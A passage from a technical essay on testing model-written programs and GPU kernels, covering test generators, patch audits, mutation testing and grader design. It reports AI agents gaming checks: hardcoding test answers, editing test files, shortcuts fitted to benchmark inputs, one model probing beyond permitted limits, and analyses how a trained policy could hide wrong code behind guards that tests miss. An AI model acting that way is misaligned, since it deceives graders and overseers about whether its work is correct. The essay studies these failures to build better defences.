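One of their examples is a problem whose input is a string of question marks and the letters a, b and c. Each question mark can become any of the three letters, and the task is to count how many times "abc" occurs as a subsequence across all the resulting strings. The solution reads the string once and keeps four totals: the number of strings so far and the number of times "a", "ab" and "abc" occur in them as subsequences.

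At each question mark, every total triples. The total for "ab" also grows by the old total for "a", and the total for "abc" by the old total for "ab", so the order of updates matters. The model listed this order as a decision point and chose `???` as a test. The correct answer is 1, because only one of the 27 strings that `???` can represent is "abc". A program that updates "a", "ab" and "abc" in that order, using each new total in the next update, returns 90.

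This branch isn't rare, since most random strings of these characters contain a question mark. For a narrow guard, the method has several gaps that a tester would need to fill:

- MIMIC lists decision points in the accepted solution. A special case that exists only in the candidate won't be on the list unless the model reads the candidate too.
- It writes fixed cases for only five branches, so a program with many special cases needs more.
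- It keeps the random inputs small, with values up to about 100,000. In the multiplication routine, such inputs would never make m equal to M, so only a fixed case could reach the special case.

One case per branch can also miss an error like the one at x = M, so the tester should ask for boundary values too. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many errors their cases expose, because they built MIMIC to improve models' reasoning.

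### Testing a suspicion with TestJack

TestJack looks for errors in model-written patches that have already passed a benchmark's tests. Each patch changes a software project to fix a bug or add a feature. An auditing model, GPT-5.5, lists the task's requirements, runs the tests to find branches they never execute, and looks for code that seems to fit the tests too closely. If the patch appears to treat a tested input as a special case, TestJack tells the model to change that input slightly and check whether the patch still works.

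One patch was for Open Library, an online book catalogue where readers can attach notes to a book. When the site moves notes to another record, some may conflict with notes already there. The program should keep both notes and report the number of conflicts. The patch always reports 1, which matched the benchmark's test because that test had exactly one conflict. In a TestJack test with two conflicts, the reference reports 2 and the patch reports 1. In another TestJack test, one note conflicts and another can move freely, but the patch cancels the whole operation, so neither note moves.

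The model seems to have written the patch to fit the test, but Yao and colleagues make no claim about its intentions. The model might instead have misread the task description, which mentions "one failure". The tests show that the patch is wrong in either case.

TestJack keeps a test only if the patch fails it and the reference passes. A second model then compares the test with the task description and rejects any test that checks for something the description doesn't require. The reference can pass such a test because it contains choices that the task left open. In one task, the description didn't specify whether a flag should be true when automatic scrolling was off. The reference set it to false and all 30 patches set it to true, which was just as reasonable.

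To avoid blaming patches for such ambiguities, TestJack ignores a failure if the description doesn't state the requirement and more than half of the models miss it. But this rule could also hide a real mistake that most models make, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

In an audit of 4,487 patches by recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement. The proportion varied from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though SWE-Marathon contributed only 28 patches. Counting the violating patches as failures lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

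The 34.4% includes every kind of violated requirement, so it doesn't measure how often models special-case tested inputs. Many of the errors may be ordinary omissions. For instance, a patch for a music server stored album cover locations in a database column it never created.

On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also compared tests that a model wrote before and after seeing patches. Tests based only on the task and its existing tests caught 13.4% of the patches that the full audit had found faulty. Auditing up to three patches per task and running the resulting tests on all the others raised this to 72.4%. The comparison somewhat favours reading the patches, because the full audit also identified faulty patches by reading them. The full audit confirmed as faulty only about half of the patches that the shared tests rejected, so a tester who reuses a test should check each new failure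 against the contract.

### Training models to write tests

Training can make a small model better at writing tests. Ma and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on tests that SAGA had produced for 15,000 problems. Its tests then rejected 89.4% of wrong programs, compared with 79.8% when the same model used SAGA without this training. The model learned from a fixed set of examples rather than by competing with a model that writes code.

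Better tests can also help train code writers. He and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 5,000 or so problems, using TACO's tests for one and HardTestGen's for the other. They then measured how often the models solved 105 other problems:

| Training tests | Solved with one attempt | Solved with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HardTestGen | 39.4% | 64.8% |

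The difference between the two training runs is clearest with ten attempts. With one attempt, the model trained with HardTestGen solves only about one more problem than the untrained model.

Joint training rewards the code writer when its programs pass and the test writer when a valid test exposes an error. The validity check is essential because a test writer rewarded for any failure could learn to write invalid inputs. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) lists CURE and UTRL among systems that use reinforcement learning to generate tests.

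Joint training should be good at finding common mistakes, including those that only rare inputs reveal, provided the test writer tries such an input. But it gives the test writer little incentive to look for mistakes that few programs contain. Suppose the test writer earns reward by exposing errors in batches of 16 programs. If half the programs contain the faulty comparison `x > M`, the input a = M, b = 1, m = M earns reward in almost every batch, even though a uniformly random input exposes the error only once in 2⁶² attempts. If only one program in 1,000 contains a certain faulty branch, just 1.6% of batches include it, so a test for that branch almost never earns reward.

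Once the code writer stops making a mistake during training, tests for that mistake no longer earn a reward, so the test writer may stop producing them. Developers should save every test that has exposed an error and keep running it, in case the mistake returns.

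## Whether a trained policy could hide wrong behaviour behind a guard

A policy that learns from test results can lose the mistakes that tests expose and keep the ones they miss. Whether it could hide wrong behaviour in this way depends on three separate claims:

- Wrong code behind a guard can pass the tests.
- The reward can favour such code over a correct program.
- A policy can put the code there deliberately.

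The miss formula shows that wrong code behind a guard can pass the tests. But this gives the policy no incentive to write such code, and a reward that favours such code doesn't show that the policy meant to hide anything.

### When a wrong shortcut pays

Suppose a correct program earns a reward of R. A wrong shortcut runs faster, so it earns R + g if it passes every test, but it earns 0 if any test catches it. If each of n independent tests exposes the error with probability q, the shortcut earns (1 − q)ⁿ(R + g) on average. It pays when

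(1 − q)ⁿ(R + g) > R.

With R = 1, the shortcut pays as long as q stays below these limits:

| Extra reward g | 5 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.095% | 0.0095% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 0.40% | 0.041% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 0.69% | 0.069% |

Rewards for kernels can make g large. Under Tehrani and colleagues' scheme, a much faster shortcut could raise the reward from about 0.5 to nearly 1, doubling it as in the bottom row. With five tests, the shortcut increases the expected reward even if it gives a wrong answer on one input in eight.

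R is the reward for the program that the policy would otherwise write, so g is 0 if a correct program could be just as fast. Suppose every test of the multiplication routine sets m to M and draws a and b at random. Folding is then faster than division, and a version with the faulty comparison `x > M` almost always passes. The correct comparison, `x >= M`, is equally fast. Folding therefore earns a higher reward than division, but the correct and faulty versions earn almost the same reward.

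Some problems are too hard for the policy to solve reliably. If an honest attempt succeeds one time in ten, its average reward is 0.1. A wrong program with no speed advantage gets a higher average reward if it passes the tests more than one time in ten. With five tests, it can do that while giving wrong answers on up to 37% of inputs.

### Why a branch that almost never runs earns almost nothing

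For a special case behind a guard, both the extra speed and the risk of failure depend on how often the guard is true. Let r be the chance that a scored input reaches the branch, w the chance that the output is then visibly wrong, and G the extra reward the program would earn if every input used the branch. Then q is rw and g is about rG. When r is small, the average reward is approximately

R + r(G − nwR).

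The branch changes the reward in proportion to r. If r is one in a million and G is 0.5, the extra speed adds at most 0.0000005 to the reward, far less than the usual error in measuring a running time. If the grader uses five tests and the branch is wrong whenever it runs, the branch lowers the average reward by about 0.0000045.

The reward therefore gives a policy no incentive to create such a branch and almost none to remove one. Suppose training runs five tests on each of 100,000 programs that contain the branch, and each test has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the error. There is a 39% chance that at least one of the 500,000 tests exposes it. Even then, one failure among 100,000 programs would barely affect the policy. A wrong branch that began as a mistake, or that the policy copied from its training data, could therefore survive training.

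A branch earns much more reward if r is large and w is small, because it then runs on the scored inputs and answers them correctly, though it may still be wrong on other inputs. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut had r = 1 and w = 0 on the benchmark's inputs, so it always passed.

### Shortcuts that are right on the scored inputs

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a search for fast kernels. In a system at Amazon, more than a thousand agents wrote kernels for the 235 problems in SOL-ExecBench, an Nvidia benchmark. The agents all used Claude Opus 5.5, whose weights stayed fixed, but the search selected programs much as training does. It kept every kernel that passed the benchmark's tests and used the kernel's speed as the reward.

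On one problem, the fastest early kernel did part of its arithmetic at low precision and ran 5.73 times as fast as the baseline. It passed every official test but failed on some other array shapes, because its rounding error grew with the number of terms in a sum. Correcting the precision cut the speed to 4.17 times the baseline, so a grader with only the official tests would have ranked the fragile kernel higher. A descendant of the corrected kernel later reached 15.20 times the baseline.

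Such failures were uncommon when Qu and colleagues tested new record-setting kernels on other shapes and on extreme values. Of these kernels, 95.9% passed and 1.8% gave wrong results on some of these inputs. The rate can be much higher elsewhere. They mention that SOL-ExecBench's developers rejected 14.5% of their own agents' submissions as reward hacks, though that figure includes hacks unrelated to wrong outputs.

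Ordinary programs contain similar shortcuts, and holding back some of the tests doesn't reliably reveal them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The agents could read and edit the test files, which made cheating easy. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On the other 145, the agents cheated or took shortcuts at these rates:

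| Agent | Hardcoded test answers | Heuristic solution |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% |

A heuristic solution works on many of the test inputs without solving the general problem. One program tried every possibility when n was 3 or less and printed 0 for anything larger. The code behind its guard was correct, and the wrong answers came from the fallback.

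Claude Code wrote 30 heuristic solutions, of which 24 failed a visible test. The held-out tests caught three of the remaining six and missed the other three. Gabor and colleagues attribute the misses to poorly chosen tests for one problem. The held-out tests were drawn at random from the same set as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps.

Held-out tests also raised false alarms. Across all 154 problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Ten were hardcoded or heuristic, and the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case.

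Language models that read the code were more accurate. Gabor and colleagues tried seven as judges, and two made no mistakes on the 145 problems with sound tests, so the held-out tests added little. But people reviewed only the 27 cases that a judge or an automatic check had flagged, plus a sample of the others, and assumed the rest were honest. A wrong branch that passed every test and looked reasonable to the judges would count as a correct solution, so the study can't show how common such branches are.

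### Whether training makes rewarded errors more common

The agents in that experiment had already finished their training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks to see what happens when weak tests supply the reward. In one set of five runs, the reward came from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and in another set it came from about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang had registered the main comparison in advance.

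A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so the errors don't average out as random grading noise would. Before training, Zhang flagged 77 tasks on which the original tests accepted programs that failed the larger test set. During training with the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for those tasks failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% for the other tasks. Some failures came from faults in the larger set. After an audit of all 2,821 of these programs, Zhang classified 47.6% as wrong code.

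Although wrong programs kept earning reward, their share of the rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 training steps. Zhang examined 11 recurring errors in programs that passed the weak tests. For nine of them, the untrained models produced the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models did. On tasks outside the training set, the model trained with weak tests did only 0.20 percentage points worse. Zhang concludes that the weak tests probably selected mistakes the model was already making, rather than teaching it to exploit the tests.

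The reward calculation helps explain this result. The experiment gave no bonus for speed, so g was 0 and a wrong program that passed received the same reward as a correct one. The training method compared eight attempts at the same task and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If correct and wrong programs both passed, it reinforced both equally. Wrong code received all the reinforcement only when every passing attempt was wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about graders that reward speed.

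Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and found no growth. For one of them, the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points. Larger models may behave differently. Zhang cites a study in which exploitation grew during training. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) cites an OpenAI analysis in which an OpenAI model probed its surroundings outside the permitted limits more often as training went on, and the training reinforced this behaviour.

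A shortcut that raises the reward can also last a long time under selection. On one of Qu and colleagues' problems, kernels timed several versions of themselves when first called and then used the fastest. The team later classed this as a reward hack and banned it. By then, it had lasted from step 3 to step 155 of the line of kernels that led to the best one, about a third of the search. The hack affected the choice of method, not the correctness of the output, but the speed reward would not have ended it.

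### Kernels that passed the hidden tests

Hidden tests remove only the shortcuts that they expose. In their work on KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues examined 453 kernels that had passed all four hidden versions of the inputs and had still beaten PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each judged the source code of every kernel:

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it, and manual review confirmed a hack | 4 |
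| Both judges flagged it, but manual review found it legitimate | 2 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

Zhang and colleagues report six remaining hacks in some places and four in others. Both judges flagged six kernels, but the manual review cleared two because they were only specialised for the given shape. The final count is four, or 0.9% of the 453.

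These are the four kernels:

| Task | Shortcut | Why it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average error over a large table of predictions | Matches the target values to rows instead of columns | Averaging a billion random values hides the difference |
| Running product of each row | Stops when the product is exactly 0 and leaves the rest of the row as zeros | Later products are normally 0 too |
| Scaling 32 vectors, each of length 1, to a combined length of 1 | Divides by √32 instead of measuring the combined length | The length is √32 unless one of the vectors is empty |
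| A recurrent network that starts from random numbers | Starts from zeros | The starting values have almost no effect after 512 steps |

The four are not all clearly hacks. The running-product kernel stops only after the product has reached 0, and 0 multiplied by any finite number is 0, so the kernel is correct for every finite input. It can be wrong only if an infinity or NaN follows, so it is a legitimate special case under a contract that excludes those values. Claude was therefore mistaken in objecting that the kernel would fail on inputs of 1 or more.

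The kernel's confusion of rows and columns looks like an ordinary indexing mistake, and using the right index would probably be about as fast. The recurrent network's reference draws new random starting values on each run, so it doesn't define a single correct output.

The scaling kernel is the most relevant to rare special cases because it works on random inputs but fails on an unusual valid one. However, it fails because it omits a case that the reference handles, and it contains no guard.

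Four is also too low a count of wrong kernels. According to Zhang and colleagues, the eight that only Claude flagged contain incorrect algebra, but its effect stays within the tolerance. Most of the 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged differ from the reference on NaNs or other edge cases, so whether they are wrong depends on the contract. Both judges had also written kernels for the benchmark. Any wrong branch that both missed would be among the remaining 405.

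### What evidence of intent would require

Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU shortcut deliberate because its guard matches the exact shape of the test input and its fallback is correct. The code shows that GPT-5.5 fitted the guard to the benchmark, but not whether the model tried to deceive the grader or read the task too narrowly. The model had seen how the benchmark generates its inputs, and may have assumed its code only had to work on inputs generated that way.

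The ReLU shortcut also differs from hidden misbehaviour in that it ran on every scored input. Code that hid wrong behaviour would be correct on the scored inputs and wrong only on inputs the policy predicted would not be tested. None of the kernels or programs that these researchers describe does this. The test reward wouldn't encourage it either, since a branch that no scored input reaches adds no reward.

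A researcher could test for intent by asking the policy for the same program many times and announcing a different set of test inputs each time. If the wrong behaviour always fell outside the announced set, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. For example, if each set is a random half of the possible inputs, an accidental error affecting a single input falls outside one set half the time, and outside ten sets in a row about once in 1,000. The researcher would have to include programs that fail the announced tests, because any wrong behaviour in a program that passes must fall outside the set.

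Other explanations would also need to be ruled out. If the policy also gets the branch wrong when someone asks for that code alone, it may be unable to write it. If the model made the same mistake equally often before training, as in Zhang's experiment, the reward didn't cause it. A written plan to avoid the tests would be strong evidence of intent, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence against it, since Gomez cites research showing that models use information they never mention in their visible reasoning.

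None of the studies above includes such an experiment. Zhang and colleagues came closest. They removed the test inputs from the prompts for the four problems with confirmed hacks and had models write new kernels, which didn't contain the shortcuts. But they didn't generate a matching set of new kernels from the original prompts, so the change could be chance. The heuristic program that printed 0 for large n had a comment in the code explaining why, which makes concealment unlikely.

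### Fresh hidden inputs

A grader can make a shortcut less rewarding than correct code by making each test more likely to expose the shortcut. Suppose each test of the ReLU kernel has a 10% chance of using negative numbers. The shortcut fails all such tests, so q is 10%. With five tests, R = 1, and g = 0.5, its average reward is 0.59 × 1.5, or about 0.89, which is less than a correct kernel earns. A larger speed bonus would require more tests with negative numbers.

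The test inputs should also change from one training step to the next, because the policy can gradually adapt to a fixed set even if it never sees the inputs. For narrow guards such as `m == M`, the grader needs a value pool that includes constants from each candidate's source code.

Qu and colleagues saved most of the time that extra tests take by running them mainly on kernels that set a new record. The tests covered 2.6% of all candidates but 94.9% of the new records. This works for a search that keeps only its best kernel at the end, but in training every reward affects the policy, including rewards for programs that nobody will use.

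Finding the weak tests before training starts may take fewer resources. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran them on both sets of tests. Among the programs that passed the smaller set, the share that failed the larger one predicted where faulty rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the faulty rewards.

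### Prompts without test inputs

Leaving the test inputs out of the prompt removes the information that GPT-5.5 used for its ReLU shortcut, but it can also remove information that an honest programmer needs. Zhang and colleagues withheld the exact array sizes as well as the values, although they argue elsewhere that writing a fast kernel depends on knowing the array sizes. A better prompt would specify the sizes and values that the contract allows, but not how the grader chooses among them.

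This protects less during training than in a single test, because over many attempts at the same task the policy can learn from its rewards what the tests accept. If kernels that work only for positive numbers keep earning full reward, training will favour them even if the prompt never mentioned positive numbers. The grader therefore needs varied inputs as well.

### Banning or justifying guards

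Written rules can reduce cheating. Gomez gave eight newer models the contest problems with faulty tests from Gabor and colleagues' benchmark, and counted an attempt as a hack if the model hardcoded an answer or edited the test files. Each condition had 360 attempts:

| What the model received | Attempts with a hack |
|---|---|
| No rule | 23.6% |
| One sentence in the prompt | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting faulty tests | 15.0% |
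| A written policy against hacking | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

The policy and tool together didn't measurably change how many problems the models solved. On problems with correct tests, hacking was close to zero even without a rule, so repairing the tests should be the first step. The results come from only nine problems and models that Gomez selected because they hacked at least 8% of the time without a rule. The hacking count also includes attempts in which a model edited a test file but submitted a correct solution. Since the models were given instructions but not trained, the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave if it were trained with a reward based on the same rule.

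A ban on all guards would go too far, because special cases in a program are often reasonable, as Gabor and colleagues point out. The folding method for m = M is a good example. A narrower ban can have only a small, temporary effect on speed. When Qu and colleagues banned kernels from timing themselves, the affected kernel lost 6% of its speed, and the search recovered the loss after about 1% of its total running time.

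A grader could instead require the policy to explain why each special case is there and supply an input that makes its guard true. The grader would then run varied inputs, some that make the guard true and some that make it false, and reject special cases that no valid input reaches. An honest policy would lose nothing, because code that never runs doesn't make the program faster.

Such a rule can't catch an error that involves no guard, and three of the four kernels in the audit had errors of that kind. Someone has to review the rest of the program too, and at the scale of a training run the reviewer would have to be another model. Zhang's exploratory follow-up suggests that reviewing becomes harder as policies improve. Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the weak tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89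 on a small model's programs but only 0.62 on its own. A second judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did about as badly on DeepSeek's programs, so the low score seems to come from errors that are harder to spot, not from a model's bias towards its own work.

If training penalises whatever the reviewer flags, the reviewer becomes one more test that the policy is trained to pass. A wrong shortcut can still raise the policy's average reward if the reviewer misses it often enough.

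## Measuring the generator and stating what a pass shows

A candidate can pass because it is correct or because the tests were too weak to expose its faults. To tell these apart, a tester can plant known faults in a correct program and count how many the tests expose. *Computing hypergeometric functions rigorously* (2016) describes a simple version of this for a library of numerical functions. Each test program tries between a thousand and a million random inputs, with tiny, huge, whole and nearly whole numbers mixed in. Inserting deliberate bugs then confirms that the tests fail when they should.

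### Planting faults in the multiplication routine

Suppose the programmer has corrected the multiplication routine, so the comparison now reads `x >= M`. The tester makes six mutants, each with one fault in the special case or its guard. The table gives the chance that one random test exposes each fault, and shows which faults the tester finds by running all 903,264 combinations from the pool of boundary values:

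| Planted fault | a, b and m uniform | a and b uniform, m = M | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fold shifts by 30 bits instead of 31 | 1 in 4.3 billion | Nearly certain | Found |
| Second fold deleted | 1 in 16 billion | 26% | Found |
| `x >= M` becomes `x > M` | 1 in 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1.1 billion | Found |
| `x -= M` becomes `x = 0` | 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 3.6 billion | Found |
| `m == M` becomes `m >= M` | 1 in 2 | Never | Found |
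| `m == M` becomes `false` | Never | Never | Not found |

With about the same amount of computation, a million fully random tests expose one fault, a million tests with m fixed at M expose two, and the pool exposes five. The pool does so well partly because M is next to a power of two. Some tests must leave m free because the fifth fault changes the output only when m is greater than M.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, applied the method to KernelBench. They planted 10,303 faults in correct kernels for 188 problems, then kept the 7,384 for which they had a witness, an input that the correct kernel passes and the mutant fails. KernelBench's own five random inputs exposed 83.1% of these. The faults they missed were mostly not simple slips in arithmetic:

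| Kind of fault | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as a plus for a minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing, such as swapped axes | 14.4% |
| Meaning, such as the wrong choice in a tie | 14.9% |
| Boundary, such as a deleted bounds check | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation, such as a missing barrier between threads | 27.8% |
| Precision, such as a 16-bit running total | 78.6% |

Boundary faults go undetected because the benchmark's array sizes leave no partly filled blocks. A tester who plants only arithmetic faults would overrate the benchmark's inputs, so it is better to report a separate score for each kind of fault and each special case.

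Choosing inputs well helped more than adding inputs. Du and colleagues used half of the planted faults to choose two inputs per problem, then tested them on the other half. The two inputs exposed 94.8% of those faults, compared with 82.9% for five random ones. The best sets usually combined one ordinary random input with one or two aimed at a particular weakness. Ordinary inputs are still necessary because only they exposed 90 of the faults. Special inputs can hide a fault. For example, if an array is mostly zeros, a wrong index often reads another zero.

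### Equivalent mutants

The sixth mutant in the multiplication example survives for a different reason. Its guard is always false, so the fallback handles every input and returns the right answer, only more slowly. A mutant that gives the same output as the original on every input is *equivalent*, and no comparison of outputs can kill it. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. The usual *mutation score* divides the number of killed mutants by the number of non-equivalent ones. No procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so the denominator is often unknown.

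The input contract affects which mutants are equivalent. If both factors must be less than m, the mutant with `x > M` is equivalent, because x can never equal M. The mutant without the second fold is also equivalent, because one fold and one subtraction are then enough. The tester needs to decide on the contract before scoring the tests.

Two programs that compile to identical machine code behave identically, so comparing compiled code settles some cases. Du and colleagues removed 456 mutants this way. Shu and colleagues tested language models on 3,302 pairs of Java programs and 1,088 pairs of C programs, and found that the models did better overall than ten older methods, including compiler comparison. But a model's label can be wrong, so it is more useful for deciding which surviving mutants to examine first than for discarding them.

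Surviving mutants often reveal real gaps in the tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examines 65 mutants that an extended set of tests had missed. Of these, 49 contained serious errors on edge cases and only nine were equivalent. In one task, a program counts how often one string occurs in another, and no test used an empty string. Other mutants survived because the task was vague, such as merging dictionaries with no rule for which value to keep when a key appears twice.

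When nobody can tell whether the surviving mutants are real faults or equivalent to the original, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single score. *KERNELMUTATE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) planted 1,646 faults in GPU kernels and excluded 571, mainly because the mutant didn't compile or the unmodified kernel failed its own check. Five random inputs detected 539 of the remaining 1,075, and longer searches detected another 77. Nine were equivalent to the original, and 450 remained unresolved. The five inputs therefore missed 12.5% of the faults known to be real, but would have missed 49% if all 450 unresolved mutants were real faults too.

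### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A high score on planted errors means little if natural errors are harder to find. For ordinary software, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which tests that killed mutants also tended to catch real bugs. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) lists ways to measure how closely mutants resemble real bugs. One is the Ochiai coefficient, which divides the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the real bug by the square root of the product of the number that fail on each. If four tests fail on the mutant, nine fail on the bug, and three fail on both, the coefficient is 3/√36, or 0.5.

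Faults that a tool plants automatically along paths that ordinary inputs already take are a worse guide to whether a generator can find natural bugs. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time in total. Many of the planted bugs had a guard that compared part of the input with a constant, so comparison splitting or a list of constants from the program made them easy to find. No fuzzer found any of the 50 known natural bugs in the same programs. The planted bugs were much closer than the natural ones to the code that fuzzers usually run.

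*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a similar gap when language models reviewed hardware designs without running them. On the same 42 designs, twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but nine of 504 planted ones. The study measured reviewers rather than test inputs, but it also suggests that a one-token change is easier to spot than an error in code that a model wrote to look right.

A tester looking for errors in special cases should therefore plant faults in the branches that the random baseline reached least often. Undoing past bug fixes is a good way to get realistic faults, because each undone fix restores an error that somebody made.

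### KernelMutate's tests of 838 published kernels

Li and colleagues also used their planted faults to choose tests for 838 machine-written CUDA kernels from three published collections. Their source-guided suite looks for code resembling the places where they had planted faults and prioritizes the kinds of input that exposed those faults. Their full suite uses a fixed list of 21 kinds of values and a few tests of other conditions, such as number formats. Both suites allow up to 32 calls per kernel and stop at the first failure.

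Testing with five random draws accepted 548 kernels, rejected 177 and was inconclusive on 113. The full suite found failures at ordinary 32-bit precision in 136 of the accepted kernels, and failures only at 16-bit precision in another 362. Other tools flagged 12 of the remaining 50, and nothing flagged the last 38.

| Tests | Kernels flagged, of 838 | Flagged at 32-bit precision | GPU hours per 1,000 kernels |
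|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 177 | 177 | 24.7 |
| Up to 32 random draws | 179 | 179 | 87.0 |
| Varied values | 289 | 289 | 112.0 |
| Boundary values | 309 | 309 | 114.4 |
| 16-bit formats | 682 | 0 | 23.7 |
| Source-guided suite | 692 | 297 | 57.5 |
| Full suite | 692 | 313 | 77.7 |

Adding up to 32 more random draws to the first five more than tripled the compute used and flagged only two more kernels, while changing the kind of input flagged over a hundred more. The 16-bit tests use so little compute mainly because most kernels fail them almost immediately.

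The source-guided suite took 26% less work than the full suite, but the experiment doesn't show that reading the source helped find anything extra, because the boundary and 16-bit tests together flag the same 692 kernels. For 16 of the accepted kernels, the source-guided suite stopped at a 16-bit failure and missed the 32-bit failure that the full suite found.

### Why these counts are not a bug rate

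The suites flagged 692 of 838 kernels (83%), but not every flagged kernel necessarily contains a bug. Most of the flags are for 16-bit inputs, which the kernels' authors may never have promised to support. Of the 362 accepted kernels with only 16-bit failures, 359 failed to run on such inputs. One of them, part of an image-recognition network, matched the reference on 32-bit inputs and rejected 16-bit ones before its own GPU code started. That rejection isn't an error for a user who needs only 32-bit numbers.

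The 136 failures at 32-bit precision are stronger evidence, but they depend on the contract Li and colleagues chose, which allows any finite input and sets both tolerances to 10⁻⁴. One kernel returns correct values for ReLU but also overwrites its input, which the reference does not change. Another adds 10⁻¹² before dividing by the length of a vector, and disagrees with the reference on extremely small numbers. It uses its custom code only for arrays of up to 1,048,576 elements. The failing test had 1.9 billion, so the kernel ran its fallback and the test did not exercise the special case.

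The totals also mix different events, because they include 58 kernels that failed during loading or setup. The collections aren't a random sample of machine-written kernels. False alarms are possible too. On a separate set with ten planted bugs and 16 kernels labelled correct, every strategy caught all ten bugs, but the full suite also flagged seven of the 16 kernels labelled correct, and the source-guided suite flagged two. The saved records aren't detailed enough to show whether those flags were justified.

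A test can also pass without running the code it is meant to check. One kernel passed 24 tests because its published version called only PyTorch instead of its own GPU function. When Li and colleagues connected that function, it returned an array with three dimensions instead of four.

### Separating errors from false alarms

When two outputs differ, the tester should first check the input against the contract and run it again. A result that changes between runs suggests a race between threads or a read of uninitialised memory.

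The tester can next check whether the reference is wrong by recomputing the answer at higher precision. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench problems whose 32-bit reference fails the benchmark's tolerance when compared with its own 64-bit version, with a difference of up to 0.74 in one of them. No 32-bit kernel can be judged fairly on these problems. The testing software can also be at fault. Mahmud removed six of 120 pairs of hardware designs because the "buggy" design was correct and had failed only through quirks of the simulator.

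A loose tolerance hides errors. One KernelBench problem applies softmax to 393,216 numbers, so the outputs average about 0.0000025. The tolerance is 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Planting that fault is a quick way to check a tolerance.

A tight tolerance or an extreme input can make correct code fail. Du and colleagues tested a sum of 4,096 terms of mixed sign. When they made the inputs 300 times larger, rounding alone pushed a correct kernel past the tolerance. They also rebuilt a fuzzing recipe from Sarkar's description, and correct kernels failed 107 times on its largest inputs. The tester should therefore run a second correct implementation on every new kind of input. If that one fails too, the input or the tolerance needs changing.

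The tolerance can matter as much as the inputs. Du and colleagues found that KernelBench-Verified's method exposes 8.5 percentage points more of the planted faults than the original check, with 4.0 points coming from the hidden inputs and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance.

Two programs can each match the reference without matching each other. With absolute and relative tolerances both set to 0.01, the outputs 0.981 and 1.019 both agree with a reference value of 1, but not with each other. Comparing a candidate with another accepted kernel can therefore produce a false alarm.

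### An order of work for a fixed budget

For a routine with a handful of guards, a tester with eight hours and one computer could divide the time like this:

| Step | Time | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the contract and list the guards | 45 min | Every comparison and constant is on the list |
| Run a million random inputs with branch counters, then the pool | 15 min | The runs finish |
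| Hold each guard true and vary everything else | 1 hour | Each branch has 3,000 clean tests |
| Have a language model write tests for each guard | 30 min | A new batch exposes nothing new |
| Plant faults in every branch and write tests for the survivors | 90 min | Two rounds in a row expose no new fault |
| Fuzz with coverage from both programs | 2 hours | An hour passes with no new branch |
| Give the unreached branches and surviving faults to a solver | 90 min | Each query has an answer or has run for ten minutes |
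| Diagnose the differences and write the report | 30 min | Every difference has a cause |

By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests of a branch rule out failure rates above one in 1,000 among the inputs that the generator draws for it. A lower limit requires proportionally more tests. A tester with only an hour would do best to run shortened versions of the first three steps, since these find the most for the least work.

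The general rule is to change the method as soon as the current one stops exposing new planted faults. In KernelMutate, for example, extra random draws achieved little. *STADS* suggests deciding when to stop from the estimated chance of a new discovery, but that estimate can be zero even when a narrow guard has never been true.

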